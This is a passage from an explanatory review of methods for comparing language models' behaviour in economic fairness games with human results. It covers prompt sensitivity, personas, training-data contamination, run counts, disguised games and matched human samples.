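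Evidence from the fairness games themselves is more limited. Araujo and Uhlig judged from their models' explanations that copying published results played little or no role. Polachek and colleagues, however, found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning referred to material from its training. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models rejected more unfair offers after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people have done in some experiments. The paper suggests that this match may reflect how often the training data describe those experiments.

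Models' explanations of their decisions are a poor way to settle the question. In Tafveez's experiments, models often cited the probability of a problem, but raising it from 10% to 70% changed their inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. The way the prompt presented the evidence could change close decisions, but the models rarely mentioned it.

### Prompts, imaginary money and repeated runs

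Small changes in a prompt can change a model's behavior by more than most human samples differ from each other. In the ultimatum experiments by Araujo and Uhlig, the larger Llama model offered about 90% of the money when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advised a person. A tester who reported only one of these numbers could call the model extremely generous or rather mean, depending on which one.

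*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) finds that the system prompt, the standing instructions given before the game, also changes behaviour in dictator games, and proposes running several neutral variations. A persona affects behaviour even more directly. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 played an onlooker with an assigned character and paid $5 to punish an $18–$12 split. It cited its "high moral identity" in its written reasoning, so it seems to have been following its character description.

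Asking models to behave like humans doesn't solve the problem. Polachek and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to decide as a person would. Most then offered more, including several that had already offered more than the villagers. If those models could predict how the villagers behave, the added sentence should have lowered their offers.

Since the models earn no real money, unpaid people are also the closer comparison for the effect of stakes. Four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models offered smaller shares as the sum grew, which the researchers describe as a move towards rational play. Students who answered a questionnaire about imaginary sums also offered smaller shares as the sum grew.

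Repeated runs of one model are a statistical problem because they all come from a single player. Araujo and Uhlig began with 100 runs per condition and settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. More runs measure the model's answer to that prompt more precisely, but they don't show how it would answer a slightly different one.

Suppose a model's average gift varies between equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. With four prompts, the overall average has a standard error of 15/√4, or 7.5 points, even if the tester runs each one 10,000 times. With 25 prompts and only ten runs of each, the standard error is about 3 points. Testers limited to 250 runs should therefore spread them across different wordings.

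### Disguised games, matched people and new games

Bose's invented content is one way to address the problem of familiar games. A tester could replace the dictator and the recipient with, say, two departments sharing a repair budget, and keep the payoffs. But a new story changes the game for people too. They share more or less depending on whose money it seems to be, as the debate over small-scale societies showed. Bose compared the models with human rates from the original experiments and did not test people on the disguised versions. A drop from 46% to 4% shows that the model's behaviour depends on the content, but people's behaviour might depend on it as well.

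A disguised game therefore needs its own human sample. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compare models with such a sample person by person, although its task isn't one of the four games. In an earlier study, 150 people each answered ten questions about whether their share of a pirate treasure was acceptable or whether they would swap it. Han and colleagues gave each model the same sequences of questions, so they could compare each person's answers with the model's. The models gave the same answer as the person 55% to 67% of the time.

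Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree. If three of four people accept a share, a model that always accepts it agrees with 75% of them, and no fixed answer can do better. Han and colleagues therefore also report how often the model's most common answer matches the most common human one. When they trained two models further on the human answers, the models moved towards the majority answer and did not reproduce people's disagreement.

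Testers can also decide beforehand what will count as a match. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) did this for a public goods game, in which players repeatedly choose how much to contribute to a common pot. Eight of eleven models fell within the preset margin in the first round, and none did in the last. People's contributions usually decline over the rounds, but those of ten of the models didn't. A study of only the first round would have found that most models behave like people.

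Matching a known result can be very easy. *General Social Agents* (2025) gives the example of a $20 dictator game in which eight people gave between $6 and $9. A model told to pick a random number from 6 to 9 fits these gifts well, but the instruction is useless for predicting other games. The paper proposes fitting a model on one set of games and testing it on new ones that should depend on the same motives. This also reduces the advantage a model gets from having the published results in its training data.

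### Judging one agent

Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times in each of the four games, and the agent gives half of the money every time, rejects half of the 20% offers, always pays to punish a selfish dictator, and always reveals the hidden payoffs.

| What the agent does | Nearest human result | What the comparison supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 50% | 17% of dictators give exactly half | It gives more than people do on average | Whether it would give less if it could take |
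| Rejects half of the 20% offers | More than half of people reject them | It is not unusually harsh | Whether it also rejects even splits |
| Always punishes | About 60% of onlookers with no other option, 17% with one | It punishes more often than people | Whether it would rather help the recipient |
| Always looks | 75% to 79% of people who must choose whether to look | It looks more often than people | Whether it is generous after looking |

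The agent's gift is far above the 28% pooled average but only about 8 points above what unpaid British players gave. The agent differs most clearly from people in always giving exactly half, which no group of 100 people would do. Adding an option to take money would show whether its gift depends on the options offered.

Matching human behavior may also be the wrong goal for an agent that acts for someone. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people rated an even split as the most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision, but judged low gifts more harshly when they came from the model. An agent that gave 28%, the human average, could therefore match human behavior more closely than one that gave half, but be less acceptable to people.

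The agent rejects about half of the 20% offers, as people do, but an agent choosing at random would too. The tester needs at least three or four offer sizes, including an even split, to tell the two apart.

An agent that punishes every time would resemble the models that Liu and colleagues tested. The tester could check for this by raising the cost of punishing and reducing the unfairness, since people punish less in both cases.

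Always choosing to see the recipient's payoff is the weakest evidence that an agent cares about the recipient. An agent doesn't tire of pressing a button, and even a completely selfish one has no reason to avoid free information. It could learn that the recipient will get $1 and take the $6 anyway. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* reports that 55% of people's choices were generous when they saw the effects, and 39% when they could avoid seeing them. The tester should compare the agent's choices in the same two conditions, and could then charge a few cents for the information. A selfish agent would stop looking, while one that cared about the recipient might pay.

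The four results are also hard to explain with one set of preferences. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an agent that is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a 20% offer has an α, or dislike of having less, of about one third. Giving half requires a β, or dislike of having more, above one half. In the Zurich version of the punishment game, an onlooker punishes only if α + β/2 is more than 1, so this agent would need a β above 1.33, which is high enough that it would throw away its own money just to reduce its lead over another player.

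The agent may instead be producing the typical response to each game separately, which it could learn from descriptions of the experiments. But people don't fit the model neatly either, since more of the Zurich onlookers punished than it predicts. To know whether the combination is unusual, researchers would have to run all four games with the same people and count how many make the agent's four choices.
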